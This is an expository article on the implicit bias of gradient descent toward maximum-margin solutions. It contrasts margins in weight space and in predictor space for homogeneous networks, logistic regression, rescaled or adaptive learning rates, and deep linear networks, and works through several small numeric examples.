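# Maximum margins in weight space and in predictor space: the implicit bias of gradient descent in neural networks

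## Margins, separable data, and the two spaces where a margin can be maximised

Implicit bias, or implicit regularisation, is the tendency of a training algorithm to reach some of the solutions that fit the training data rather than others, when the loss function contains no explicit penalty that favours them. It matters most for modern neural networks, which usually have far more adjustable weights than training examples. Many settings of the weights therefore label every training example correctly, and most of these do poorly on new data. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and in practice it tends to reach settings that do well. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) reviews what theorists have proved about which settings it reaches.

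Most accounts of implicit bias in classification involve a margin. A classifier's margin is, roughly, how far it is from misclassifying the training example it gets right by the least. It must be measured relative to some scale, because multiplying every output by ten makes the margin ten times as large without changing any decision. The scale can be the size of the weights or the size of the function the network computes with them, and the classifier with the largest margin can depend on which is used. Gradient descent updates the weights, so its bias appears first as a large margin relative to their size. Whether the resulting function also has the largest margin relative to function size depends on the architecture, which determines how the network combines its weights.

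### Separable data and a loss with no minimum

Take a training set of $n$ inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, each a vector of $d$ numbers, with labels $y_i$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$. A network with weights $w$ (all of them, strung into one long vector) turns an input $x$ into a single number $f(x;w)$, and the sign of that number is the predicted label. The score of example $i$ is

$$q_i(w) = y_i\, f(x_i;w),$$

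which is positive exactly when the network gets the example right. A network can separate the data if some choice of weights makes every score positive. The data are linearly separable if a linear predictor can do this: a vector $\beta$ with output $\beta\cdot x$. There is no bias term, meaning no constant added to the output, so the decision boundary of a linear predictor passes through the origin.

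Training lowers the total loss $J(w)=\sum_i \ell(q_i(w))$, where $\ell$ is either the logistic loss $\ell(q)=\log(1+e^{-q})$ or the exponential loss $\ell(q)=e^{-q}$. The logistic loss is the two-class form of the cross-entropy loss used in practice. Theorists like the exponential loss because it makes the algebra shorter, and the two losses are nearly equal when the score $q$ is large and positive. At a score of 5, the logistic loss is 0.00672 and the exponential loss is 0.00674.

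If $\beta$ separates the data, then so does $2\beta$, which doubles every score and therefore has a smaller loss. As $\beta$ is scaled up further, both losses keep falling towards 0 but never reach it.

The same happens in a homogeneous network. Multiplying all the weights of such a network by a number $c>0$ multiplies its output by $c^L$, where the fixed number $L$ is called the order. Fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU units (units that compute $\max(0,z)$) are homogeneous if they have no biases and no skip connections, which are links that carry a layer's input past the layer. The order is then the number of layers. Vardi adds that biases in the first hidden layer preserve homogeneity. Schechtman and Schreuder (2025), in *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks*, show that if every score is positive at $w$, then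 $J(cw)<J(w)$ for every $c>1$. So the infimum of $J$ is 0, and $J$ can approach it only if the norm of the weights grows without bound.

The loss therefore has no minimiser for the weights to converge to. Making the weights larger without changing their direction leaves the sign of every prediction unchanged, so only the direction $w/\lVert w\rVert$ matters for classification. Weights converge in direction when their norm grows without bound while $w/\lVert w\rVert$ approaches a limit. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) ask which separating direction a training run follows, since there are generally many and the loss can be driven to zero along any of them.

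The margin matters because of the exponential tail of the loss. If one example scores 1 and another scores 2 in a fixed direction, scaling the outputs by a factor $s$ makes their exponential losses $e^{-s}$ and $e^{-2s}$. At $s=1$ the lower-scoring example contributes less than three times as much as the other; at $s=10$ it contributes about 22,000 times as much. The slope of $e^{-q}$ has the same magnitude as its value, so the two examples are weighted in the same ratio in the gradient. Late in training, nearly all of the gradient comes from the examples with the lowest scores. Vardi notes that a loss with a polynomial tail brings a different bias, and Gunasekar and colleagues describe the bias under squared loss as much more fragile.

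### The same question asked of weights and of functions

The parameter-space margin of a homogeneous network is the smallest score on the training data after scaling the weights to Euclidean norm 1:

$$\gamma(w)=\min_i q_i\!\left(\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}\right)=\frac{\min_i q_i(w)}{\lVert w\rVert^{L}}.$$

The predictor-space margin is the smallest score after scaling the predictor itself to norm 1. For a linear predictor this is $\min_i y_i\,\beta\cdot x_i / N(\beta)$, where $N$ is the chosen vector norm. With the Euclidean ($\ell_2$) norm, the margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training point, and the predictor that maximises it is the maximum $\ell_2$-margin predictor, or hard-margin support vector machine. With the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, a different predictor usually maximises the margin.

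Either margin leads to a problem of minimising a norm under constraints:

| | Parameter space | Predictor space |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | all the weights $w$ of the network | the vector $\beta$ |
| Minimise | $\lVert w\rVert^2$ | $N(\beta)$, for a named norm $N$ |
| Subject to | $y_i f(x_i;w)\ge 1$ for every $i$ | $y_i\,\beta\cdot x_i\ge 1$ for every $i$ |
| Same as maximising | $\min_i q_i(w)/\lVert w\rVert^L$ | $\min_i y_i\,\beta\cdot x_i/N(\beta)$ |

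Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, give a short argument for the last row. Let $u$ be a direction of norm 1 with positive margin $\gamma$. The weights $cu$ have smallest score $c^L\gamma$, so they satisfy the constraints once $c$ reaches $\gamma^{-1/L}$. The minimum squared norm of admissible weights in that direction is therefore $\gamma^{-2/L}$, which falls as $\gamma$ rises, so the direction that minimises the norm is the direction with the largest margin. In a two-layer network, for example, the minimum squared norm is 4 for a direction of margin 0.25 and 2 for a direction of margin 0.5. The same argument with $L=1$ covers linear predictors, where the minimum norm is $1/\gamma$.

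The 1 in the constraints is only a convention. Replacing it with 7 would lengthen the solution without changing its direction. Gunasekar and colleagues point out that this depends on homogeneity, because without it different target scores can lead to different separators, and there is no special reason to choose 1.

The Euclidean norm in the parameter-space problem comes from gradient descent, not from the network. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, find that other optimisers lead to other norms.

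### Where gradient flow ends up

The central theorem comes from Lyu and Li's paper and its sequel, *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2020). Both study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps, so the weights follow the differential equation $dw/dt=-\nabla J(w)$. ReLU units have a kink at zero, where the Clarke subdifferential, a standard generalisation of the gradient, replaces the ordinary gradient.

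Suppose gradient flow trains a homogeneous network on the logistic or exponential loss, and at some moment the total loss falls below $\ell(0)$, the loss of a single example with score zero. Then the loss tends to 0, the norm of the weights tends to infinity, and $w/\lVert w\rVert$ converges to the direction of a KKT point of the parameter-space problem, meaning a point that meets the first-order conditions for an optimum.

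The threshold $\ell(0)$ is 1 for the exponential loss and $\ln 2\approx 0.693$ for the logistic loss. A total loss below $\ell(0)$ guarantees perfect training accuracy, because the terms of the sum are positive, so each term is also below $\ell(0)$ and each score is positive. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) combines the two papers' results into one statement and gives the threshold as 1 for both losses. That is slightly too high for the logistic loss, under which a single misclassified example with a score of $-0.5$ has a loss of only 0.97.

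The theorem places no condition on the network's width or the scale of its initial weights. It describes only the late phase of training, after the loss reaches the threshold, and showing that training gets that far requires a separate argument.

Lyu and Li's proof rests on a smoothed stand-in for the margin. For the exponential loss it is

$$\tilde\gamma(w)=\frac{\log\frac{1}{J(w)}}{\lVert w\rVert^{L}},$$

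which lies below the true margin by at most $\log n/\lVert w\rVert^L$, a gap that closes as the weights grow. Write $\rho=\lVert w\rVert$ for the length of the weights and $u=w/\rho$ for their direction. Homogeneity gives $w\cdot\nabla q_i(w)=L\,q_i(w)$, by differentiating $q_i(cw)=c^Lq_i(w)$ in $c$ at $c=1$. This fixes how fast the weights lengthen:

$$\tfrac12\frac{d\rho^2}{dt}=L\sum_i e^{-q_i}q_i\;\ge\; L\,J\log\tfrac1J .$$

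Under gradient flow the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared speed of the weights, and that squared speed splits into an outward part and a sideways part:

$$-\frac{dJ}{dt}=\left(\frac{d\rho}{dt}\right)^2+\rho^2\left\lVert\frac{du}{dt}\right\rVert^2 .$$

Dividing this equation by $\tfrac12\, d\rho^2/dt$ and using the inequality above it yields

$$\frac{d\log\tilde\gamma}{dt}\;\ge\; L\left(\frac{d\log\rho}{dt}\right)^{-1}\left\lVert\frac{du}{dt}\right\rVert^2 .$$

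So the smoothed margin never falls, and it rises whenever the direction of the weights turns. The margin is bounded on the unit sphere, so the squared turning speed, measured per unit of $\log\rho$, has a finite integral over $\log\rho$. Since $\log\rho$ goes to infinity, there are arbitrarily late times at which the direction hardly turns. Lyu and Li show that the weights nearly satisfy the KKT conditions at such times, and that every limit point of the directions satisfies them exactly.

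A finite total of squared speed does not prevent endless wandering. Something that moves at speed $1/s$ from $s=1$ onwards meets this condition and still travels infinitely far. Lyu and Li built a smooth homogeneous function, shaped like a Mexican hat, on which the direction circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky ruled this out for actual networks by proving that the path of $w/\lVert w\rVert$ has finite length. Their proof requires the network's output to be "definable", which loosely means that it belongs to a large class of functions that cannot oscillate endlessly. The class includes everything built from polynomials, exponentials and maxima in finitely many steps, and so it includes the usual layers. Ji and Telgarsky also tracked the margins of every training image in CIFAR, an image data set, while they trained a version of the AlexNet classifier without biases, which is a homogeneous network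 of order 5. The margins settled down as the theorem predicts, although the training used stochastic gradient descent, which the theorem does not cover.

Convergence is slow. Lyu and Li show that the norm of the weights grows in proportion to $(\log t)^{1/L}$, while the loss shrinks like $1/\big(t(\log t)^{2-2/L}\big)$. In a three-layer network, $\log t$ doubles between times $10^3$ and $10^6$, so the norm grows by only about a quarter. When Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits with a constant step size, its normalised margin was still rising slowly after 10,000 passes over the data.

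Real training takes finite steps on random batches of data. Lyu and Li cover finite steps only for smooth networks, which excludes networks with ReLU units. Schechtman and Schreuder cover ReLU networks and random batches with a constant step size, but they must assume that the margin stays bounded away from zero late in training. They prove that the weight directions approach the set of KKT directions, which is weaker than converging to one of them. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) shows that the normalised margin also grows in networks that are only nearly homogeneous.

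### What a KKT point guarantees

When we minimise a smooth function without constraints, every minimum has a zero gradient. Maxima and saddle points do too, so a point with zero gradient is only a candidate minimum. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions are the counterpart for problems with inequality constraints, an analogy that Vardi and his co-authors use.

With constraints, the gradient of the objective need not vanish at the optimum. It only has to be in balance with the constraints that are holding the solution in place. For the parameter-space problem, $w$ is a KKT point if every score is at least 1 and there are numbers $\lambda_i\ge 0$ such that

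$$w=\sum_i \lambda_i\,\nabla q_i(w),\qquad \lambda_i=0\ \text{ whenever } q_i(w)>1 .$$

Only the examples that score exactly 1, called the support vectors, appear in the sum. By the equation, any small change that shortens the weight vector to first order must also lower the score of at least one support vector, which breaks a constraint. However, a step with no first-order effect on the length or the scores can still shorten the weight vector without breaking a constraint, as at a saddle point.

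A simple argument explains why gradient flow should produce this equation. With the exponential loss, the weights move with velocity $\sum_i e^{-q_i}\nabla q_i(w)$. If they eventually grow along a fixed direction, $w$ must be roughly parallel to that velocity, and so a positive combination of the gradients $\nabla q_i(w)$. The coefficients $e^{-q_i}$ are negligible except for the lowest-scoring examples, so rescaling $w$ to make the lowest score 1 gives the KKT conditions. Ji and Telgarsky prove that velocity and weights do align when the gradients of the network's output vary continuously enough, which holds for squared ReLU units but not for plain ReLU units.

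Schechtman and Schreuder treat the margin as a function on the sphere of weights with norm 1. They show that the directions of the KKT points are exactly the critical points of this function with positive margin, where a critical point is one at which the function's suitably generalised gradient along the sphere contains zero.

For a linear classifier that trains $\beta$ directly, the constraints are linear and the KKT conditions guarantee a global optimum, so gradient descent on plain logistic regression finds the maximum $\ell_2$-margin predictor. In a deeper network the scores are not concave functions of the weights, and the KKT conditions no longer guarantee a global optimum. Lyu and Li remark that it is easy to construct cases in which gradient descent misses the largest margin, and call convergence to KKT points "perhaps the best we can hope for in our setting". Their theorem is therefore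 weaker than their paper's title suggests. Vardi and colleagues later found networks, some very small, in which the KKT point is not even a local optimum.

### What a function costs in weights

Gradient descent thus has a bias towards small weights at a given score. How this bias affects the learned function depends on how many weights, or how large, a network needs to compute a given function. Weights with different norms can compute the same function. Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, begin with a single ReLU neuron, $x\mapsto v\max(0,a\cdot x)$, with weights $v$ and $a$. Dividing $v$ by a positive number and multiplying $a$ by the same number leaves the function unchanged. If $v=8$ and $\lVert a\rVert=2$, the squared norm of the weights is $64+4=68$. Rescaling to $v=4$ and $\lVert a\rVert=4$ reduces it to 32, while rescaling to $v=0.01$ and $\lVert a\rVert=1600$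 raises it to more than two and a half million. The smallest squared norm that rescaling can achieve is always $2|v|\,\lVert a\rVert$, reached when $|v|=\lVert a\rVert$.

The induced penalty, or representation cost, is this cheapest price. For an architecture whose weights $w$ compute the linear predictor $\mathcal P(w)$, it is

$$R(\beta)=\min\{\lVert w\rVert^2 : \mathcal P(w)=\beta\}.$$

With $R$ in hand, the parameter-space problem translates into predictor space. The constraints $y_i f(x_i;w)\ge1$ depend on $w$ only through the function it computes. So one may first choose $\beta$, then choose the cheapest weights that compute it:

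$$\min_{w:\; y_i\,\mathcal P(w)\cdot x_i\ge 1}\lVert w\rVert^2\;=\;\min_{\beta:\; y_i\,\beta\cdot x_i\ge 1} R(\beta).$$

If $w^*$ solves the left-hand problem, then $\beta^*=\mathcal P(w^*)$ solves the right-hand one. If $\beta^*$ solves the right-hand problem, the smallest-norm weights that compute it solve the left-hand one. Gunasekar and colleagues state this for linear networks. Ongie and Parhi extend it to general parametric models trained with an explicit penalty on the weights. In that setting, the function space must also include functions that are limits of networks of the given form but that no such network computes exactly. This isn't an issue for the usual kinds of linear networks, since they can compute every $\beta$.

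In a homogeneous linear network of order $L$, multiplying the weights by $c$ multiplies $\beta$ by $c^L$, so $R(c\beta)=c^{2/L}R(\beta)$ for $c>0$. The quantity $R(\beta)^{L/2}$ therefore scales as a norm does, and minimising $R$ under the constraints is the same as maximising a predictor-space margin relative to $R^{L/2}$. The architecture determines $R$, and so determines how this margin is measured. If $R$ depends only on the Euclidean norm of $\beta$ and increases with it, the minimum-norm weights compute the maximum $\ell_2$-margin predictor. Otherwise they may compute a different predictor, and $R^{L/2}$ may not be a norm. For ReLU networks with more than two layers, Ongie and Parhi prove that the corresponding quantity violates the triangle inequality, though their proof does not cover some cases, such as networks with a single input or a single output.

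The equivalence holds for global minimisers, but gradient flow guarantees only a KKT point. Gunasekar and colleagues warn that the stationary points of the two problems need not correspond. This is because the map from weights to functions can be flat. Suppose that one coordinate of $\beta$ is the product of two weights that appear nowhere else in the network, and that both are zero. Changing both by a small amount $\varepsilon$ changes the coordinate by only $\varepsilon^2$, which is zero to first order. The KKT conditions in weight space therefore hold automatically for these two weights, however much the network could gain by making the coordinate larger. In predictor space the coordinate is an ordinary variable, and changing it by $\varepsilon$ changes the scores by an amount of order $\varepsilon$, so the first-order conditions can fail. A stationary point for the weights can thus give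 a predictor that satisfies the constraints but is not stationary in predictor space. For this reason, Gunasekar and colleagues proved the behaviour of their architectures separately in predictor space instead of deducing it from their general theorem on weights.

The converse can also fail. Vardi and colleagues point out that a network may compute the maximum-margin predictor without maximising the margin in parameter space, because its weights may have a larger norm than that predictor requires, like those of the lopsided neuron above.

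### One training point

A data set with a single example is enough to make the choice of yardstick visible. Let the input be $x=(1,2)$ with label $+1$, and let the predictors be linear without bias, $\beta=(\beta_1,\beta_2)$. The only constraint is

$$\beta_1+2\beta_2\ge 1,$$

which half of the plane satisfies. The vectors $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(3,-1)$ all qualify, with scores of 1, 2 and 1. Now take a new input, $(1,-0.7)$. Its output is $\beta_1-0.7\beta_2$, and the three vectors give $1$, $-0.7$ and $3.7$. Two of them label the new input $+1$ and the other labels it $-1$, and the training data cannot settle which is right.

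A norm, or an induced penalty, picks out an answer. As $r$ grows from zero, the set of all vectors with norm at most $r$ first touches the line $\beta_1+2\beta_2=1$ at the minimum-norm solution. A disc, a square and a diamond touch the line at different points, and the label of the new input depends on whether $\beta_1$ exceeds $0.7\beta_2$ at that point. The architecture determines the shape of the growing set through $R$. It also determines whether there are stationary points away from the point of contact, where gradient descent may converge instead.

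## A single-layer linear classifier, with and without rescaled weights

The simplest network, $f(x;\beta)=\beta\cdot x$, has one layer and one output, and its weights are the predictor itself. Each predictor has exactly one set of weights, so the induced penalty is $R(\beta)=\lVert\beta\rVert^2$ and the parameter-space margin equals the predictor-space margin in the $\ell_2$ norm. Training this model on the logistic loss is ordinary logistic regression.

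Separable data are common when the inputs have more coordinates than there are examples. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) notes that linearly independent inputs are separable. It also argues that the maximum $\ell_2$-margin direction is unique, because if two directions shared the largest margin, the direction of their average would have a larger one.

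### Where logistic regression ends up

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent finds this direction from any starting weights, provided that the constant step size $\eta$ is small enough. For the logistic loss, small enough means $\eta<8/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the largest singular value of the matrix of inputs. After $t$ steps the weights are

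$$\beta(t)=\hat\beta\,\log t+\rho(t),\qquad \hat\beta=\arg\min_\beta \lVert\beta\rVert^2\ \text{ subject to }\ y_i\,\beta\cdot x_i\ge 1\ \text{for every } i .$$

The residual $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every data set and never grows faster than $\log\log t$. The first term therefore dominates, and $\beta(t)/\lVert\beta(t)\rVert$ converges to $\hat\beta/\lVert\hat\beta\rVert$. The starting weights and the step size affect only the residual.

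On separable data the gradient is never zero at finite weights, but gradient descent with a small step drives it towards zero. This can happen only if every score grows without bound. As explained above, almost all of the gradient then comes from the support vectors because of the loss's exponential tail. The sum of their updates grows without bound, so the starting weights become negligible. Any direction that the weights converge to therefore satisfies the KKT conditions and, for a linear classifier, has the maximum margin.

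This argument assumes that the direction converges. The full proof avoids this assumption by substituting $\hat\beta\log t+\rho$ into the update and checking that it balances, which also explains the logarithm. Under $\hat\beta\log t$, a support vector has score $\log t$, so its exponential loss is proportional to $1/t$. To follow $\hat\beta\log t$, the weights must grow by about $\hat\beta/t$ per step, and a sum of support vectors with coefficients of order $1/t$ supplies that growth. An example that scores 1.5 under $\hat\beta$ contributes only of order $t^{-1.5}$ per step, and these contributions have a finite sum, so they shift the weights by a bounded amount. If a support vector has coefficient zero in $\hat\beta$, there may be no finite residual $\rho$ that balances the update, because no finite residual makes an exponential zero. Soudry and colleagues show that such data sets have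 measure zero, and that the direction still converges on them, slightly more slowly.

For the single training point $x=(1,2)$ with label $+1$, the only support vector is $x$, so $\hat\beta=cx$ for some $c>0$. The constraint $\hat\beta\cdot x=5c=1$ gives $c=0.2$ and

$$\hat\beta=(0.2,\,0.4).$$

The decision boundary lies at distance $1/\lVert\hat\beta\rVert=\sqrt5\approx2.24$ from the training point $x$. This is the length of $x$, so no line through the origin can be further from it. The output on the new input $(1,-0.7)$ is $0.2-0.28=-0.08$, so the classifier labels it negative. The output is negative because the new input makes an angle of more than 90 degrees with the only training point.

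### How long the limit takes

According to Soudry and colleagues, the distance between $\beta(t)/\lVert\beta(t)\rVert$ and its limit shrinks like $1/\log t$ for almost every data set, while the loss shrinks like $1/t$. Halving the distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from ten thousand to a hundred million. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, describes late training as mostly lengthening the weight vector while slowly rotating it.

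The single-point example has an exact solution for gradient flow on the exponential loss. The weights move only along $x$, and the score is $q(t)=\log(e^{q(0)}+5t)$. If training starts at $(3,-1)$, the classifier already labels the training point correctly, with a score of 1. Its output on the new input is 3.7 and falls by 0.08 for each unit increase in the score. The new input's label therefore flips to negative only when the score passes 47.25, at time $t\approx 7\times10^{19}$, when the loss is about $3\times10^{-21}$. If training starts at $(0.3,-0.1)$, which has the same direction and a tenth of the length, the flip comes at $t\approx 22$. The weights converge to the same direction from both starting points, but after $t\approx 22$ the two runs give the new input different labels for any practical training time.

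Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) recall in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* that gradient descent on the squared loss converges to the perfect fit closest to the starting weights. For example, the vector $(3,-1)$ outputs exactly 1 on the training point, so with a target of 1 its squared loss is zero and training never moves it. With an exponential-tailed loss, the starting weights don't affect the limit, but they still affect the result of any finite run.

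*Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson et al., 2019) shows that $1/\log t$ is the best rate with a fixed step size, and that steps which grow as the gradient vanishes improve it to $\log t/\sqrt t$ for the exponential loss. According to *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026), theorists have reduced the gap between the margin and its maximum to order $1/t$ by dividing each step by the length of the gradient, and to $\log t/t^2$ with accelerated methods.

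The growing norm also makes the validation loss misleading. If the maximum-margin predictor misclassifies even one validation example, the loss on that example grows in proportion to $\log t$, so the validation loss rises even while the number of errors stays the same or falls. Soudry and colleagues observed this pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a case their theorem does not cover. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. This is weak evidence that a slowly growing margin helps, because most of the improvement came before the network fit all its training data. At epoch 400, the validation error was already 9.1%, and the network still misclassified 0.07% of its training images. Linear predictors can also reach a good error rate without approaching the limit. Shamir (2020) proved in *Gradient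 Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data* that their error bound improves until the number of steps roughly equals the number of examples and stays essentially optimal from then on.

### The early stage

Soudry and colleagues' expansion describes the weights at large $t$. In *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, Bao (2026) studies how soon the weights point roughly in the maximum-margin direction, measured by the cosine of the angle between the two. Bao assumes inputs of length at most 1 and a small step size, and proves that, after an initial escape from any bad start, the cosine rises at least in proportion to $\log\log t$, up to a ceiling that depends on the data. A lower bound of the same form shows that small steps cannot do essentially better at this stage.

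If $\gamma$ is the margin of the data, the guaranteed cosine reaches only about $\gamma$ in general and $\sqrt\gamma$ for favourable data. For $\gamma=0.1$, the angles are 84 and 72 degrees. In Bao's simulations the weights quickly aligned much more closely than this, and the reason is still unknown.

Other work from 2026 studies steps so large that the loss at first goes up and down. Gong and Li (2026), in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, prove that gradient descent from zero weights with step size $1/\epsilon$ reaches loss $\epsilon$ within a number of steps polynomial in $\log(1/\epsilon)$, where the degree depends only on the margin and the rank of the data. Wen, Wen and Teng (2026), in *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression at the Edge*, prove that for $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions with a small enough margin,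 the oscillation lasts on the order of $(\log\eta)^{\min(n-2,\,d-2)}$ steps in the worst case, where $\eta$ is the step size. This disproved a conjecture that its length has a bound independent of the step size.

Both results concern the loss, and a tiny loss does not imply a nearly maximal margin. Large steps can still improve the direction of the weights. With the single training point and the logistic loss, one step of size 1,000 from $(3,-1)$ adds about $269\,x$ to the weights and flips the predicted label of the new input. With several training points, such a step weights the examples by their initial losses rather than by their coefficients in $\hat\beta$, so the resulting weights generally point in a different direction from $\hat\beta$.

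### Rescaled weights

Now write each coordinate of the predictor as $\beta_j=s_ju_j$, where the scales $s_j>0$ are fixed, and train $u$ instead of $\beta$. The network can still compute every linear predictor, since $u_j=\beta_j/s_j$ recovers the weights. Its output is

$$\sum_j s_ju_jx_j=u\cdot\tilde x,\qquad \tilde x=(s_1x_1,\dots,s_dx_d),$$

so training $u$ is plain logistic regression on the rescaled inputs $\tilde x_i$. By Soudry and colleagues' theorem, $u$ converges to the direction that minimises $\lVert u\rVert^2$ subject to $y_i\,u\cdot\tilde x_i\ge1$. Substituting $u_j=\beta_j/s_j$ turns this into

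$$\min_\beta\ \sum_j\frac{\beta_j^2}{s_j^2}\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,\beta\cdot x_i\ge1\ \text{ for every } i .$$

The objective is the induced penalty $R(\beta)$ of the rescaled model. Using a coordinate with a large scale adds little to this penalty, because a small weight there has a large effect.

With $s=(4,1)$, the training point becomes $\tilde x=(4,2)$, which has squared length 20, so $u=\tilde x/20=(0.2,0.1)$ and $\beta=(0.8,0.1)$. The output on the new input is $0.8-0.07=0.73$, so the classifier now labels it positive.

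| | $\beta=(0.2,\,0.4)$ | $\beta=(0.8,\,0.1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weights $u$ for $s=(4,1)$ | $(0.05,\,0.4)$ | $(0.2,\,0.1)$ |
| $\beta_1^2+\beta_2^2$ | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| $\beta_1^2/16+\beta_2^2$ | 0.1625 | 0.05 |
| Distance from boundary to training point | 2.24 | 1.24 |
| Margin relative to $\lVert u\rVert$ | 2.48 | 4.47 |
| Output on $(1,-0.7)$ | $-0.08$ | $0.73$ |

Gradient descent still maximises the Euclidean margin of the weights it trains, which is 4.47 for the new solution and 2.48 for the old one. But the new boundary is only a little more than half as far from the training point as it could be. In the plane of predictors, the set of vectors with penalty at most $r^2$ is an ellipse four times as wide as it is high. As $r$ grows, the ellipse first touches the line $\beta_1+2\beta_2=1$ at $(0.8,0.1)$, whereas a growing disc first touches it at $(0.2,0.4)$.

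A much milder rescaling would also change the label. With one training point, the solution is proportional to $(s_1^2x_1,\,s_2^2x_2)$, so the output on the new input has the same sign as $s_1^2-1.4\,s_2^2$. The label is positive when $s_1/s_2$ exceeds $\sqrt{1.4}\approx1.18$.

On some data sets, rescaling changes nothing. Consider the training points $(-1,2)$ and $(2,-1)$, both with label $+1$. The constraints $-\beta_1+2\beta_2\ge1$ and $2\beta_1-\beta_2\ge1$ force both coordinates to be at least 1, so $(1,1)$ minimises the weighted sum of squares whatever the scales. *The Implicit Bias of AdaGrad on Separable Data* (Qian and Qian, 2019) describes a family of such cases. It also proves that if the examples are drawn from a continuous distribution and there are at least as many examples as coordinates, there is a positive probability that AdaGrad's rescaling has no effect on the limit.

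### Learning rates and units

Fixed scales are equivalent to giving each coordinate its own learning rate. A gradient step on $u$ uses the chain rule, $\partial J/\partial u_j=s_j\,\partial J/\partial\beta_j$, so

$$u_j\leftarrow u_j-\eta\,s_j\frac{\partial J}{\partial\beta_j}\qquad\text{means}\qquad \beta_j\leftarrow\beta_j-\eta\,s_j^2\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial\beta_j}.$$

The two procedures produce the same sequence of predictors from matching starting weights. With $s=(4,1)$, the first coordinate's learning rate is 16 times the second's, and a ratio of just over 1.4 is enough to change the new input's predicted label.

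By contrast, changing a single learning rate shared by all coordinates leaves the limit unchanged as long as the steps are small enough. Gunasekar and colleagues explain the difference with a general theorem on steepest descent, which measures the length of each step in a chosen norm. For the exponential loss on separable data and small enough steps, steepest descent reaches the largest margin in that same norm. The norm $\sqrt{\sum_j v_j^2/s_j^2}$ gives exactly the update above.

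The rates can also change during training. AdaGrad divides each coordinate's step by the square root of the sum of its past squared gradients, plus a small constant. Qian and Qian prove that on separable data these rates settle to positive limits $h_j$, and that the weights converge to the direction minimising $\sum_j\beta_j^2/h_j$ under the usual constraints, so $h_j$ takes the place of $s_j^2$. In their example with a single data direction and the small constant set to zero, AdaGrad always gives the coordinates equal magnitude. For the training point $(1,2)$ the result is $(1/3,1/3)$, which labels the new input positive with an output of 0.1. The limits $h_j$ depend on the gradients during training, so the starting weights and the step size can influence the final direction. Adam also rescales each coordinate adaptively, and its limit depends on whether its own stabilising constant is zero.

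Changing the units of the inputs has the same effect. If the first coordinate is a length in metres, recording it in units of 25 centimetres multiplies every value by 4, so the training point becomes $(4,2)$ and the new input becomes $(4,-0.7)$. Plain gradient descent then finds the weights $(0.2,0.1)$ and gives an output of 0.73. The predicted label has changed, even though the measurements carry the same information. Dividing each input coordinate by its standard deviation, a common preparation step, is also a choice of $s$. The maximum $\ell_2$ margin classifier therefore depends on the units chosen for the inputs.

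Many linear classifiers add a constant $b$, the intercept, to their output, which can be done by appending a coordinate equal to 1 to every input. Soudry and colleagues point out that gradient descent then minimises $\lVert\beta\rVert^2+b^2$, whereas the standard support vector machine leaves $b$ out of the penalty. Appending 10 instead of 1 reduces the intercept's term to $b^2/100$, which brings the result closer to the standard machine. Giving the intercept its own learning rate also changes how much it counts in the penalty. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (Mor and Carmon, 2025) allows for this in its analysis of classifiers with several classes.

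## Fully connected linear networks with one output and with several

Rescaling the coordinates was enough to change the new input's label, although the rescaled model could compute every linear predictor. Extra layers also leave the set of available predictors unchanged. Consider a network without activation functions,

$$f(x;w)=W_L W_{L-1}\cdots W_1\,x ,$$

in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer and each connection has its own weight. With one output, $W_L$ is a single row, and the product of the matrices is the row vector $\beta^\top$. Even a single unit in each hidden layer is enough to compute any $\beta$. With $L=1$ the model is logistic regression.

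### The cheapest weights for a predictor

The squared norm of all the weights is $\sum_l\lVert W_l\rVert_F^2$, where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The Frobenius norm of a product is at most the product of the Frobenius norms, so $\lVert\beta\rVert\le\prod_l\lVert W_l\rVert_F$. The arithmetic mean of positive numbers is at least their geometric mean. Together these give

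$$\frac1L\sum_{l}\lVert W_l\rVert_F^2\;\ge\;\Big(\prod_l\lVert W_l\rVert_F^2\Big)^{1/L}\;\ge\;\lVert\beta\rVert^{2/L}.$$

Both inequalities become equalities for the weights

$$W_l=\lVert\beta\rVert^{1/L}\,v_l v_{l-1}^\top ,\qquad v_0=\frac{\beta}{\lVert\beta\rVert},\quad v_L=1,$$

where $v_1,\dots,v_{L-1}$ are any unit vectors. These layers all have the same norm. Each has rank one, so it responds to a single direction of its input, and that is the direction in which the layer before it writes its output. The induced penalty is therefore

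$$R(\beta)=L\,\lVert\beta\rVert^{2/L},$$

as Gunasekar and colleagues state. For every $L$ it increases with the Euclidean norm of $\beta$, so the minimum-norm weights compute the maximum $\ell_2$-margin predictor at every depth.

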